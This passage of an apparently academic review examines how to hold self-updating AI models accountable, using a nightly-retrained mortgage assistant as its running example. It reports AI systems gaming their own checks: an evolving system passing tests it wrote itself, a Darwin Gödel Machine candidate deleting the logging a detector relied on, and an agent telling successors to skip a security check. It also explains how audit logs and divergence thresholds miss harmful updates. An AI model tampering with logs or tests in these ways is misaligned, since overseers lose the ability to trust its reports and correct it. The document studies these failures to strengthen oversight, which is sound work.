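C = (cases that both *h₁* and *h₂* get right) / (cases that *h₁* gets right).

Suppose version 40 gives correct advice to 900 of 1,000 test customers and version 41 gives it to 920, but only 855 of the original 900 still get correct advice. Then C is 855/900, or 0.95, and the update has made 45 customers worse off. An approver who saw only the two totals would not know about them.

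High compatibility tends to limit how much an update can improve the model. It also requires someone to know the right answers. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, which has no universally agreed definition or test, and experts could well disagree about whether a mortgage suits a particular customer. With nightly updates, small losses also accumulate. If the assistant scored 0.99 every night, the losses fell at random and it never recovered any of them, only about 67% of the answers it originally got right would still be right after forty nights. The lender would need to compare each version with the one it launched as well as with the previous night's.

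Until the remedies improve, Hatherley thinks that in high-stakes work it may often be best to use models simple enough for people to understand. He points out that such models often perform as well as opaque ones, and that the combined performance of the person and the model is what matters. With a small decision tree, a record of the update would come close to an explanation, because a reader could see which rule had changed. A decision tree cannot talk with customers about mortgages, but the lender could use one to decide which loans are suitable and use the language model for the conversation.

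### Disclosure above a threshold

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, focus on the person who has to use information about an update rather than on the model. They describe several reasons she may be unable to use it. It may never have been logged in a usable form. It may be buried in technical documents, scattered across departments or unavailable in the time she has to decide. Or she may have it but find it too technical, abstract or detailed. Better record-keeping solves the first problem but can make the last one worse.

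They reject telling users about every update, which would overload them, and telling them nothing, which would let behaviour change silently. Stopping updates altogether isn't a solution either, since the system would gradually stop fitting the world around it. Their proposal is to disclose an update when the system has moved far enough from where it started. The provider first chooses a set of measurements, such as accuracy and robustness. If **m**(t₀) is the list of results at deployment and **m**(tᵢ) the list after update *i*, the rule is

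disclose the update if Δ(**m**(t₀), **m**(tᵢ)) > ε,

where Δ is a measure of the difference between the lists and ε is the threshold. In the simplest version, Δ adds up the absolute changes in each measurement. The rule covers only updates that keep the system within the limits set when it was assessed. Larger changes call for reassessment, a return to an earlier version or some other escalation.

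Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the rule with a system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or monitor and re-evaluate. The provider retrains the system after eight months of use because new scanner software has altered the images. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases change category more often. Under the proposal, doctors would see a short banner warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. They could tap it to see comparisons, and auditors would get a much fuller log.

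They then imagine that, four days after the update, a junior doctor keeps a patient under observation instead of arranging a transfer, and the patient deteriorates as a result. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew the system had changed. Disclosure is meant to close this gap by documenting that the provider reported the change, the hospital acknowledged it and the doctor received a usable warning.

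Whether the rule would catch such a change depends on what the lender chose to measure. Suppose the lender tracks the assistant's accuracy on product questions, which rises from 0.94 to 0.95, and its complaint rate, which stays at 0.03. The changes add up to 0.01, below a threshold of 0.05. If the lender had also thought beforehand to track how often the assistant recommends unsuitable loans to low-income test customers, and that rate rose from 0.02 to 0.09, the total would be 0.08 and the update would trigger a disclosure.

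Comparing every version with the one at deployment is a sensible way to catch gradual change, but once the assistant has passed the threshold and stayed there, every later update triggers a disclosure. A system that updates nightly would then produce an alert every morning, which is the overload the rule was supposed to prevent. The lender could reset the baseline after each disclosure, but if it did so too readily, the assistant could drift a long way without triggering an alert.

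Ferrario and Hatherley do not say outright who should set the threshold, but their account suggests the provider. They say that providers and deployers should decide how finely to specify the measurements, that these choices need justifying case by case, and that the assessment file should contain the reasons. If an update falls below the threshold, the provider bears documented responsibility for treating it as unimportant. The provider also has the strongest reason to avoid alarming its customers. The lender is both provider and deployer, so it would be deciding how much of its own assistant's behaviour to report. The record should at least show who chose ε and the measurements, and every later change to them.

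Ferrario and Hatherley also infer too much from an acknowledgement when they suggest that people who have acknowledged a disclosure show appropriate reliance in their later decisions. A junior doctor who dismisses a disclosure banner at three in the morning may have learned nothing from it, yet she will appear fully informed in the log.

### Whether accountability needs a "why"

The case against records, put in premises, is roughly this:

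1. A forum can hold someone to account for harmful behaviour only if it can learn why the behaviour occurred.
2. An update record gives what changed, when it changed and who approved it.
3. With a neural network, nobody can work out from these facts why the new version behaves as it does.
4. So an update record alone does not allow a forum to hold anyone to account.

Søgaard's and Hatherley's arguments support the third premise, at least for experts who can only read the record. Experts who can also run experiments on stored versions may learn more. The second premise is slightly unfair, because a good record includes the approver's reasons. The main weakness is in the first premise, because "why" could refer to the model or to the people responsible for it. The argument needs it to refer to the model, but Bovens's definition of accountability requires the actor to explain and justify its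 own conduct. The lender must therefore say why it let version 41 advise customers, which is a different question from how the model's weights produced one piece of advice.

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, similarly distinguish mechanistic explanation from justification. A self-driving car's stop for a pedestrian can be justified as lawful and safe without explaining how the software turned camera images into braking. But justifying a decision isn't necessarily easier than explaining its mechanism. Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms* reports Vredenburgh's view that it isn't enough to give the reasons for a decision without saying why they are the right criteria. If the lender released version 41 because the tests passed, it would still have to say why those tests were good enough for an assistant that was rewriting itself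 every night.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, replies most directly to the argument. Doctors often cannot foresee the results of a treatment, yet people hold them to a standard of care and punish those who fall below it. Kroll wants the same for software. The people in control of a system chose to use it for some purpose, so they must have had grounds for thinking it adequate. They should publish those grounds, along with their assumptions and design choices, and test the system properly, which matters more than explaining each thing it does. He thinks deploying an inadequate system should be called malpractice.

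Kroll's own example shows that sound procedure still requires some understanding of the model. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers are more likely to repay. Kroll says critical evaluation should reject such a model, since nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. To do that, evaluators first have to discover that the model relies on clothing. They can if clothing is a listed input, but they might never discover something similar that a language model has picked up from thousands of conversations.

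Regulators have used both approaches. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, describes American guidance that asks banks to document their models' design, validate them, and let independent staff challenge them with enough influence to force changes. Rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also require a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific principal reasons, and in 2022 the regulator stated that this applies even if the lender's technology is too complicated to understand. A bank might therefore satisfy its supervisors by following good procedures and still have to explain a refusal to an applicant.

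For ordinary software, then, the appeal to a reliable procedure is a good reply. Self-modification weakens it, because it is unclear what has the track record. Version 41 had existed for only a few hours when it gave the bad advice. The update routine had produced forty earlier versions without a known disaster, which is some evidence of reliability, but all forty had passed the same tests, and those tests could have missed the same fault in every version. The forty versions were also not independent trials, because each version writes the training material for the next, so a fault that appears one night can influence what the assistant learns on later nights.

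The procedure may also be more reliable for some people than for others. Hatherley discusses *computational reliabilism*, the theory that people are justified in accepting a system's output if the system is demonstrably reliable. He objects that reliability can differ between the whole population, a local community and patients with a particular disease, and that there is no obvious reason to prefer one level. For example, an assistant that gives suitable advice 99% of the time could do much worse for customers on modest incomes, so the overall figure would give those customers little reason to trust its advice.

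Even solid evidence of reliability is of limited use after something has gone wrong. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a trustworthy system gives people good reasons to accept its output, whereas an accountable one lets them allocate blame when the output is wrong. A forum can allocate some of that blame by comparing the lender's procedure with a standard of care. If the lender never tested its assistant on low-income customers, the forum can criticise the lender without knowing which of the 200 pairs caused the harm.

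The forum may need to know more if it also wants the lender to prevent a recurrence. The lender can restore version 40 without understanding what went wrong, but the next night's training might bring the fault back. To remove the fault and keep the nightly updates, the lender needs at least a rough idea of what sort of training material caused it. Ferrario and Hatherley offer a suitably modest standard, by which a person can "say why" an output changed if she understands enough to identify and communicate the basis of the change and act on it, even without a complete causal account.

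Kroll's reply also depends on the lender keeping an honest file. After the complaint arrives, the lender has a strong incentive to invent good reasons for its choice of tests. Its stated reasons are therefore very weak evidence of care unless someone can prove that they were in the record before night 41.

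## What update records can prove, from formal and engineering work

Engineers have largely solved the problem of proving that the lender's reasons were on file before night 41, because software can make later changes to a record's order or contents detectable. Making the record capture what matters about an update is harder, and engineers have only begun to test designs for systems that update themselves.

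### How an audit trail works

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail with three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters sit inside the tools engineers already use and write an entry whenever a training run starts, an evaluation finishes, a version goes live or someone changes a prompt template. Each entry carries fixed identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so an investigator can connect a training run to a later release.

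People write the other entries, which are approvals, waivers and attestations. An approval gives permission, for example to use a dataset or release a version. A waiver permits a departure from a normal control, under stated conditions or for a limited time. An attestation is a statement that someone has signed off, such as that a licence covers the training data. Ordinary engineering logs tend to leave these decisions out, and recording them in the same sequence as the technical events is the most useful part of the design.

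All entries share a basic format, to which a sector can add its own rules. Ojewale and colleagues describe, as an example, a high-risk profile that requires an approval before any completed deployment. The mortgage assistant would break that rule on its first night unless the profile let one approval cover a whole routine. A person would have to decide whether to allow that, because software cannot.

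The store layer only accepts additions, and it links the entries in a hash chain. Each entry contains a digest calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's digest. Suppose someone at the lender edits the entry for night 41 after the complaint, adding a test that nobody ran. The entry's stored digest no longer matches its contents. If they correct that digest, the entry for night 42 no longer matches, because its digest was calculated from the old one. Each further correction breaks the next entry, up to the end of the file. A checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first entry that fails.

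This protection depends on someone outside the lender holding a copy of the latest digest, because whoever controls the whole file could change an entry and recalculate every digest to match. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures, an external timestamping service, or a ledger that a neutral party runs for several organisations. Even then, the chain proves only that an entry has not changed since somebody wrote it, so it cannot reveal a test score that was false when recorded.

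In the use layer, auditors can filter the entries to reconstruct a timeline, compare two releases, or export part of the trail for an outside body. The system can also log those exports to record who looked at what. A supplier that won't share its training data can publish a signed reference to its own log, with digests and a few harmless details. The lender's auditor could then confirm which original model the assistant came from without seeing the supplier's data.

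To protect privacy, the design favours digests and redacted summaries of customer conversations, with the full text in a separate log under stricter access. A digest can confirm that a conversation is unaltered, but the text can't be recovered from it. If the lender deletes the full text after 90 days and the complaint arrives in month four, the trail will prove little more than that a conversation took place.

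Ojewale and colleagues built part of the design as a small open-source Python library. It records training runs, evaluations, approvals and requests to the model in a chained file, and can check the chain. They call it a proof of concept and have not tested it in a working organisation. They want later studies to examine how developers, auditors and regulators use such trails, and whether the trails change anyone's behaviour. So far the work shows that a company could build an audit trail without rebuilding its software.

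### The missing cause

The trails provide traceability, Ojewale and colleagues write, "but not causal explanation". Pu and colleagues, in their survey of self-improving systems, help to show what else an investigator would need, because they separate three kinds of attribution:

- *Technical contribution* concerns which changes affected the outcome. Engineers find out by experiment, for example by removing one component and checking whether the behaviour changes.
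- *Operational responsibility* concerns who had which duties and whether they fulfilled them. The evidence includes assigned roles, the information people had and what they did to recover from the failure.
- *Governance accountability* concerns who must explain the outcome and put it right. The evidence is in records of authorisation, delegation and review.

An audit trail can supply most of the authorisation records and some of the evidence about duties, but only the materials for an experiment on the technical question. If the lender kept version 40 and the 200 question-and-answer pairs, its engineers could retrain version 41 without the pairs about affordability and see whether the bad advice disappeared. They might need many runs, because pairs can interact with each other and with earlier updates.

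### Binding the weights to the data

An audit trail built for models that people update is a loose fit for one that changes its own weights every night. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, starts from the self-updating case. The paper responds to the guidance on model risk that banks follow, which assumes that the model in use is the one that somebody validated. Nagaraj proposes a chain that covers the model itself:

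h₀ = Hash(W₀), and after that hₜ = Hash(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ)).

Wₜ is the weights after update *t*, Bₜ is the batch of data used in that update, and ‖ means joining items end to end. For version 41, the lender would calculate a digest of the 200 pairs, join it to the new weights and the chain digest of version 40, and calculate a digest of the whole. Altering the weights, the data or any earlier version would change the final digest.

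In a small test, Nagaraj built a chain of ten updates, shifted the weights at the third update by 0.01 and recalculated everything after it. All eight digests from the third onwards changed, so a validator who had kept only the original final digest would have noticed the change.

With this chain, the lender could give the ombudsman a stored copy of version 41 and the 200 pairs, and he could confirm that they match what the lender committed to at the time. He could not tell from the chain whether training on those pairs produced those weights, because the formula can be applied to any weights and any data. To establish that, someone would have to repeat the training exactly and get the same weights.

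### Behavioural divergence

A digest changes completely whether an update altered one weight or all of them, so it identifies a version without showing how different that version is. Nagaraj finds that the size of the change in the weights is also a poor guide, because changes of equal size can have unequal effects on behaviour. Nagaraj tested pairs of equal-sized weight changes on a toy classifier with 24 adjustable numbers. The change in the direction that most affected the training error altered the outputs about 2.3 times as much as one at right angles to it, though this ratio is specific to the setup.

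Nagaraj therefore measures behaviour directly. At launch, the firm and its validator choose a *reference set*, a fixed list of test inputs. After each update they compare the old and new versions on that list. The *behavioural divergence* of update *t* is

δₜ = Σᵢ Σ_y pₜ₋₁(y | xᵢ) ln [ pₜ₋₁(y | xᵢ) / pₜ(y | xᵢ) ],

where xᵢ is one of the reference inputs, *y* is a possible output, and *p* is the probability that a version gives that output for that input. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when both versions give every output the same probability on every reference input, and it grows as their answers move apart.

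Some models update so often that logging each step would be impractical. For these, Nagaraj keeps a running total of divergence in the model's behaviour and writes an entry only when the total since the last entry exceeds a threshold, ε. In simulations of 500 steps with ε at 0.005, a frozen model produced no entries, a slowly learning one produced 29, and a fast-learning one produced 128.

These simulations used the same toy classifier and 80 reference inputs. Nagaraj presents the results as checks that the formulas behave as the theory predicts, and they provide little evidence of how well the method would work at a bank.

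### Night 41 under a logging threshold

Suppose the reference set includes a borderline applicant, whom the assistant either refers to a human adviser or advises by itself. Version 40 refers her 90% of the time. The update on night 41 lowers this to 80%, and the update on night 42 restores it to 90%. The assistant's other answers stay the same, and the running total starts at zero. The two divergences are

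δ₄₁ = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.80) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.20) ≈ 0.037

δ₄₂ = 0.80 ln(0.80/0.90) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.10) ≈ 0.044

With a threshold of 0.05, the system writes no entry for the harmful update on night 41. On night 42 the total reaches 0.081, so the system writes an entry for the update that undoes the harmful one. During the day between the two updates, applicants like her are twice as likely to get advice without an adviser.

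The measure behaves this way because it registers the size of a change, not whether the change was good. Repairing the fault counts for slightly more than causing it. The total also adds up movement in every direction, so Nagaraj describes it as a measure of activity and warns against reading it as distance from the validated model. After night 42 the assistant answers exactly as it did on night 40, yet the total has risen by 0.081. Comparing each version with version 40 would avoid counting both the change and its reversal, but at the same threshold it would miss both nights.

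An investigator opening this log months later would find an entry for night 42 and might well suspect the wrong update. Version 41 may have left no trace, depending on which part of the design the lender followed. Nagaraj's formula gives every update a digest, but the assembled system calculates chain digests only when it writes an entry. If the lender used the assembled system, nothing in the chain would identify the version that gave the customer her advice.

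A threshold of 0.03 would catch both nights. But if an ordinary night moves the assistant by 0.005, this threshold would also produce an entry every week when little had happened. I think the lender should log every update, since 365 short entries a year cost almost nothing, and use the threshold only to decide when to alert someone.

Nagaraj also describes an alarm that subtracts the normal amount of movement at each step and adds up the rest. When the total reaches a lower level, the new version must go through 24 hours of *shadow testing*, in which it runs alongside the old one without affecting customers. At a higher level, a person must sign off. This alarm would also be late here. If it subtracted 0.005 a night, the total would be about 0.032 after night 41 and 0.071 after night 42, so an alarm set at 0.05 would sound after the fault had gone.

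The divergence measures changes only on inputs in the reference set. If every reference applicant has a salary, the assistant could stop referring self-employed people to advisers and the divergence would still be zero. Nagaraj says the set should span the range of inputs the model receives, which is hard for an assistant that holds open-ended conversations. A set fixed at launch will also lack questions about any mortgage the lender introduces later. The example is also simplified to two outcomes. A language model can produce too many answers to list, so the lender would have to sort them into categories or estimate the probabilities from samples.

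Nagaraj also proves that records alone cannot reveal every small change to a model, so periodic direct inspection remains necessary.

### An approval gate, as measured and as planned

An approval gate can stop an update from reaching customers, which measurement alone cannot do. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) sets out a detailed gate for Tantular Cyber, an open-source tool that looks for security flaws in code on the user's own computer. Conventional scanners decide which flaws to report, and a small language model explains them in Indonesian. Under the plan, an automated loop would use feedback and curated data to improve the explanations, but no new model would reach users until people approved it.

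Ghifiardi and Rachman measured the tool as it stands and published in advance the rules for judging the first round of improvement, but they have not run the improvement loop. On 33 synthetic test cases, the scanners found 43 of 47 flaws and raised 8 false alarms. Just 57% of the explanations cited only evidence shown to the model, compared with 95% for another small model.

Ghifiardi and Rachman also tested a shorter prompt against an approval rule they had written beforehand. The share of explanations that stuck to the evidence rose from 56% to 72%, but this measure left out the 8 of 80 new explanations that cited no code. Counting those as failures lowers the figure to 65%. The shorter prompt also made the advice on fixing flaws worse in 12 paired cases and better in none. The rule allowed a loss of no more than one case on that check, so they rejected the prompt, though someone looking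 only at the headline score would probably have accepted it.

The planned gate is stricter. A candidate must pass a set of yes-or-no conditions before its quality score counts at all:

- It does no worse overall on the safety checks.
- It leaks none of the fake secrets planted in the test material.
- It makes no more exaggerated claims or errors than before.
- Its general Indonesian stays within a set margin.
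- The scanners' report stays identical, byte for byte.
- The record holds a complete digest for every response.

If the candidate passes and its improvement clearly exceeds a margin chosen in advance, it becomes eligible to be the default. With weaker evidence, it can be an optional profile or stay in research.

The plan also divides the work. A proposer suggests changes and sees only development cases, and an operator runs the approved jobs. An independent evaluator keeps the hidden test cases and sets the thresholds before seeing results. A review board decides on release, and no member may be the sole reviewer of their own research. At the lender, the same engineers chose the training routine and the tests, so separating these roles would have changed how they worked.

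No one has yet tried any of this on a model whose weights have changed, and the first round won't test that either, because it covers only prompts and the evidence shown to the model. A board that meets to consider each release is also very different from the lender's situation, where there is a new version every night. Finding out whether approvers could keep up would require studies of people.

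The lender could copy one feature of Tantular Cyber without waiting for results, which is that the language model cannot alter what the scanners report. A bad update can therefore spoil an explanation without hiding a flaw. The mortgage assistant both judged the loan and explained it, so one bad update could affect both the judgment and the explanation.

### When the running version is not the approved one

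During baseline tests at Tantular Cyber, Ollama, the program that ran the models, converted two model files when it first loaded them, in the middle of an experiment. The conversion was automatic, and nobody had requested it. The first answers came from the old files and the rest from the new ones. The testing software had recorded the files' digests only at the start, so the original report misidentified the model files used for most of the run.

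Ghifiardi and Rachman now record the digests again after each part of an experiment. They plan to record them before and after every response, and to exclude results whenever a digest changes or is missing. The mortgage lender would need something similar, because an entry showing that the gate accepted version 41 does not prove that version 41 answered a particular customer. A digest stored with her conversation could help prove that it did.

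When Ghifiardi and Rachman audited their published results, they could not reproduce the 57% figure because they had not kept the individual outputs. The run had also started before its listed code version existed. They disclosed both problems and plan a new baseline.

Incomplete records of this kind are common among AI research systems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 systems that carry out parts of scientific research. Code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%.

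### Evidence about updates, successors and the update process

A gate that works well on one night still leaves much unproven. Pu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claims, each of which needs its own evidence: claims about a single update, about its successors (the later versions that inherit the change), and about changes to the process that makes updates.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | At the lender |
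|---|---|---|
| This update helps and breaks no requirement | The old and new versions compared on independent tests | Versions 40 and 41 advising the same test customers |
| Later versions keep the gains and protections | Repeated tests of versions that inherited the change | Regular tests from version 41 to version 141 |
| A new update process makes better updates | Both processes run from the same start with equal resources | Two copies of version 41, one under each routine |

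Later versions need their own tests. In the experiment by Roesner and Kohno, an agent told its successors to skip a security check. Pu and colleagues report that the instruction survived further rounds of untampered training tasks. In the tested run, it disappeared when the tasks explicitly penalised the flaw. So an investigator who found nothing wrong with the data for nights 42 to 141 could not conclude that version 141 was sound.

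Pu and colleagues propose that a sequence of versions should pass only if every mandatory requirement holds at every scheduled test. In the borderline applicant's case, versions 40 and 42 would both pass, so an auditor who tested only those two would miss the version between them that gave the bad advice.

An approval gate also has more chances to fail when a system uses it every night. Suppose the lender's tests have an independent 1% chance each night of wrongly accepting a worse version. The chance of at least one mistake in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. Pu and colleagues describe statistical methods that spread a fixed allowance for error over all the attempts. If the lender allowed a 5% chance of a mistake per year and divided it equally among the nights, the chance each night could be no more than about 0.014%. Tests that reliable would need far more cases than most test suites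 contain.

Reusing the same tests causes a different problem, because the results can shape later candidates until they fit the tests rather than the customers. With REUSE, a method in the survey, the system learns only whether a candidate passed, not its score. The method's guarantee assumes that the tests were independent of the system at the start and that the system receives no other information about them.

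Changing the update process has the widest effects. Pu and colleagues separate what a system does, the rules by which it learns, and the procedure that revises those rules. If the assistant adds a line to its prompt about checking affordability, it changes what it does, and if it alters how it picks the 200 pairs, it changes how it learns. If it rewrites the procedure for revising how it picks pairs, it may affect every later update, and the manager's approval before launch then covers a routine the lender no longer runs.

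Few studies test whether changing an improvement process helps. Pu and colleagues cite a review by Chen and colleagues of 114 studies, 26 of which claimed to improve such a process. Only four of the 26 compared the old and new processes from the same starting point with equal budgets. In the other 22, it is hard to tell how much of any gain came from the new process rather than from a better starting point or more computing.

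### Systems that can edit their own auditing

A self-modifying system may also be able to change the tests and logs that people use to judge it. The survey describes work by Guo and colleagues in which evolving systems wrote their own tests and could keep passing them while doing worse on sealed tests. Having someone outside the system decide what to accept reduced the decline.

Another case in the survey is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that rewrites its own code. In an experiment on hallucinated tool use, one candidate version removed the logging that a hidden detector relied on, without fixing the underlying fault. A system that keeps whatever scores well can keep a change that breaks the measurement without any intention to deceive, and an update meant to save time could remove the same lines.

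A hash chain offers little protection when a change to the logging code leaves information out of later entries. The old entries would still be intact and the new ones would link to them correctly, so the chain would pass its check even though the information was never recorded. If the lender expects an entry every night, it will notice a missing one. But it may not notice that entries no longer include the affordability tests, unless something outside the assistant requires that field. After a change to the logging code, later entries are good evidence only if someone has independently checked the new code.

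Pu and colleagues recommend keeping final approval, the highest-level permissions and the power to restore earlier versions outside the parts a system can modify. A system may propose a new safeguard but should not be the only one to approve it. They infer this from tampering that researchers have observed, and say the approach still needs to be tested for effectiveness. Some designs already follow the recommendation in part. AHE excludes its verifier and tracing tool from the files the system may edit. L3M requires someone other than the improving program to control the specifications and evaluation criteria, but it has no proof of safety for a whole session.

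Both the store and the capture layer have to be out of the system's reach. The emitters that Ojewale and colleagues describe are inside the training and serving software. That is convenient when people maintain the software, but an assistant that can rewrite its training script could also rewrite the emitters. The lender would have to use a separate program to observe training, and keep the reference set, the thresholds and the rollback mechanism where the assistant cannot write to them.

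When the tests need to change, Pu and colleagues suggest running the old and new tests on the same frozen versions of the assistant, which shows whether a higher score reflects a better assistant or an easier test. The lender would need to have kept those versions, and a person would still have to judge which test was right.

Before the assistant can edit its own logging code, someone at the lender has to give it permission. If the lender records that permission in a store the assistant cannot alter, the entry will predate any gap the assistant creates in the log. An ombudsman who can't find out what happened on night 41 could then at least ask the person who gave the permission why.

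## Experiments on whether training data reveal how a model will behave

Suppose the lender's record is complete and nobody has tampered with it. On night 41 a reviewer has the 200 question-and-answer pairs, the training settings, the test scores, and the weights from before and after the update, with enough time to read everything carefully. Whether she could tell that the assistant was about to give bad advice depends on how well training data predict behaviour. Researchers have studied this by training models on data they chose or generated and then questioning the models. People made the updates in most of these experiments, so applying the results to a system that updates itself is an inference.

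### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task.

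They also ran two comparisons, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Models trained on secure code did not start giving harmful answers, and neither did models trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching. The teaching examples also contained insecure code, so the difference was in the request.

A reviewer can reject bad data without foreseeing all its effects. Anyone reviewing the training file would have seen thousands of insecure programs, which is a good reason to reject the update. Rejecting it would also have prevented the dangerous medical advice, which a reviewer before 2025 would have had no particular reason to expect.

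She would need to see the users' requests as well as the answers, though, to tell the teaching examples from the others. This is awkward for a lender that protects privacy by keeping only redacted summaries of customer conversations. If a summary includes the assistant's answer but not why the customer asked, it may not be enough for her to make that distinction.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had preregistered. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point this out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and repeat the experiment on many more models.

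### The same data with different results

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a training run. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun.

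Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. A reviewer who expected every model to repeat the GPT-4o result would have been wrong about most of them.

She could have done better by also considering which model was being trained. Larger models were more susceptible (correlation with size 0.67), and both consistent cases had more than 200 billion weights. Models that behaved best before training also tended to deteriorate most, though Schreiber and Goldstein caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Either way, a good safety score for version 40 of the mortgage assistant is weak evidence that version 41 will be safe.

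The amount of training also mattered. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model for about 40 steps of 128 examples each and saved copies along the way. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 but showed no significant broader misalignment until later. The examples before and after step 8 came from the same dataset, so reading them would not have helped anyone predict the change. A reviewer would have needed the number of steps and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

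Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Early stopping may not always eliminate the problem. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an appendix to Schreiber and Goldstein's study reports that it removed the misalignment in one model but only suppressed its expression in another.

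Eight steps use 1,024 examples. At 200 pairs a night, the mortgage assistant would pass that number on its sixth night. A reviewer who examined each night's data separately might decide every time that it contained too little bad material to matter. These experiments do not show whether many small updates have the same combined effect as one long training run, but the lender should probably review the accumulated data as well as the latest batch.

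Training data can affect a model's behavior through features that a human reader would ignore. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed at first to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but much of this recovery came from a difference in response length. When the researchers matched the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A reviewer who judged the data by its meaning would have attributed the initial recovery to the wrong cause.

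### Bad data behind good data

A real training set usually contains much more good material than bad. Dubiński and colleagues tested such a mixture by training GPT-4o on thousands of recipes. All the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when the questions mentioned the sea. For example, 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none for a user who was bored on a road trip.

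Researchers use the term *conditional misalignment* for harmful behaviour that appears only when a question resembles the bad part of the training data. The effect was larger when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that looked like code. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for these prompts was still 22.3%.

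Reading the training data would have been more useful here than looking at the test scores. The standard tests showed almost no problem, but anyone who read the recipes could have noticed that the fish recipes were poisonous, then tested the model with questions about fish. Measuring behavioural divergence would have missed much of the problem unless the reference set happened to include such questions.

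The bad examples can also be in an earlier update. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless conversations. Even after 10,000, models could look fine on standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled code. A reviewer who saw only the latest update would have found nothing objectionable. She would have needed the record of the earlier update to know to test the model with code-like prompts.

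Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the teaching examples, which had first appeared harmless. The model gave a significant number of misaligned answers when questions mentioned an educational purpose. The teaching requests seem to have changed which prompts triggered the harmful behaviour rather than preventing it. The record should still include these requests, because testers can use them to decide which prompts to try.

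Putting only one overall misalignment score beside the data would be a mistake. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall scores can misbehave in quite different ways, and that a low score can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. Such scores can also count a loss of ability as a change in behaviour. At the lender, a model might score low because excellent answers about savings accounts offset much worse ones about affordability.

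### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

A reader could see that something was wrong with the insecure code and poisonous recipes, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that reading the training data doesn't always reveal a problem. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They trained a second model, the student, on those numbers without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The researchers called this effect *subliminal learning*.

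Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure and described it in detail. They kept only outputs made up of three-digit numbers and separators, leaving 10,000 examples for each dataset. They then asked each student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. A reviewer who read the entire dataset would have seen only numbers, and could have studied them at length without learning that the student would develop a preference for wolves.

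*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the work behind the leading explanation. That work showed that the transfer depends on *divergence tokens*, the rare positions in the lists where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. Hiding those positions from the student during training mostly removes the effect. The paper also cites work which found that an instruction such as "love cats" acts on the teacher much like a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to its internal activity. When the student learns to reproduce the teacher's lists, it acquires a similar vector and, with it, the preference.

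This would explain why subliminal learning occurs mainly when the teacher and student are built on the same original model, because the same adjustment may have a different effect in another model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer in both directions between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo, using preferences for cats, dogs and tigers. The table gives the share of 5,000 answers that showed the preference.

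| Student and teacher | Animal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, OLMo teacher | Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| | Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| | Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| OLMo student, Qwen teacher | Cat | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| | Dog | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| | Tiger | 11.3% | 6.2% |

According to the paper, the preferences did not transfer. The tests covered only two models and three animals, but they support the idea that a shared origin matters.

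### What lineage adds to reading the data

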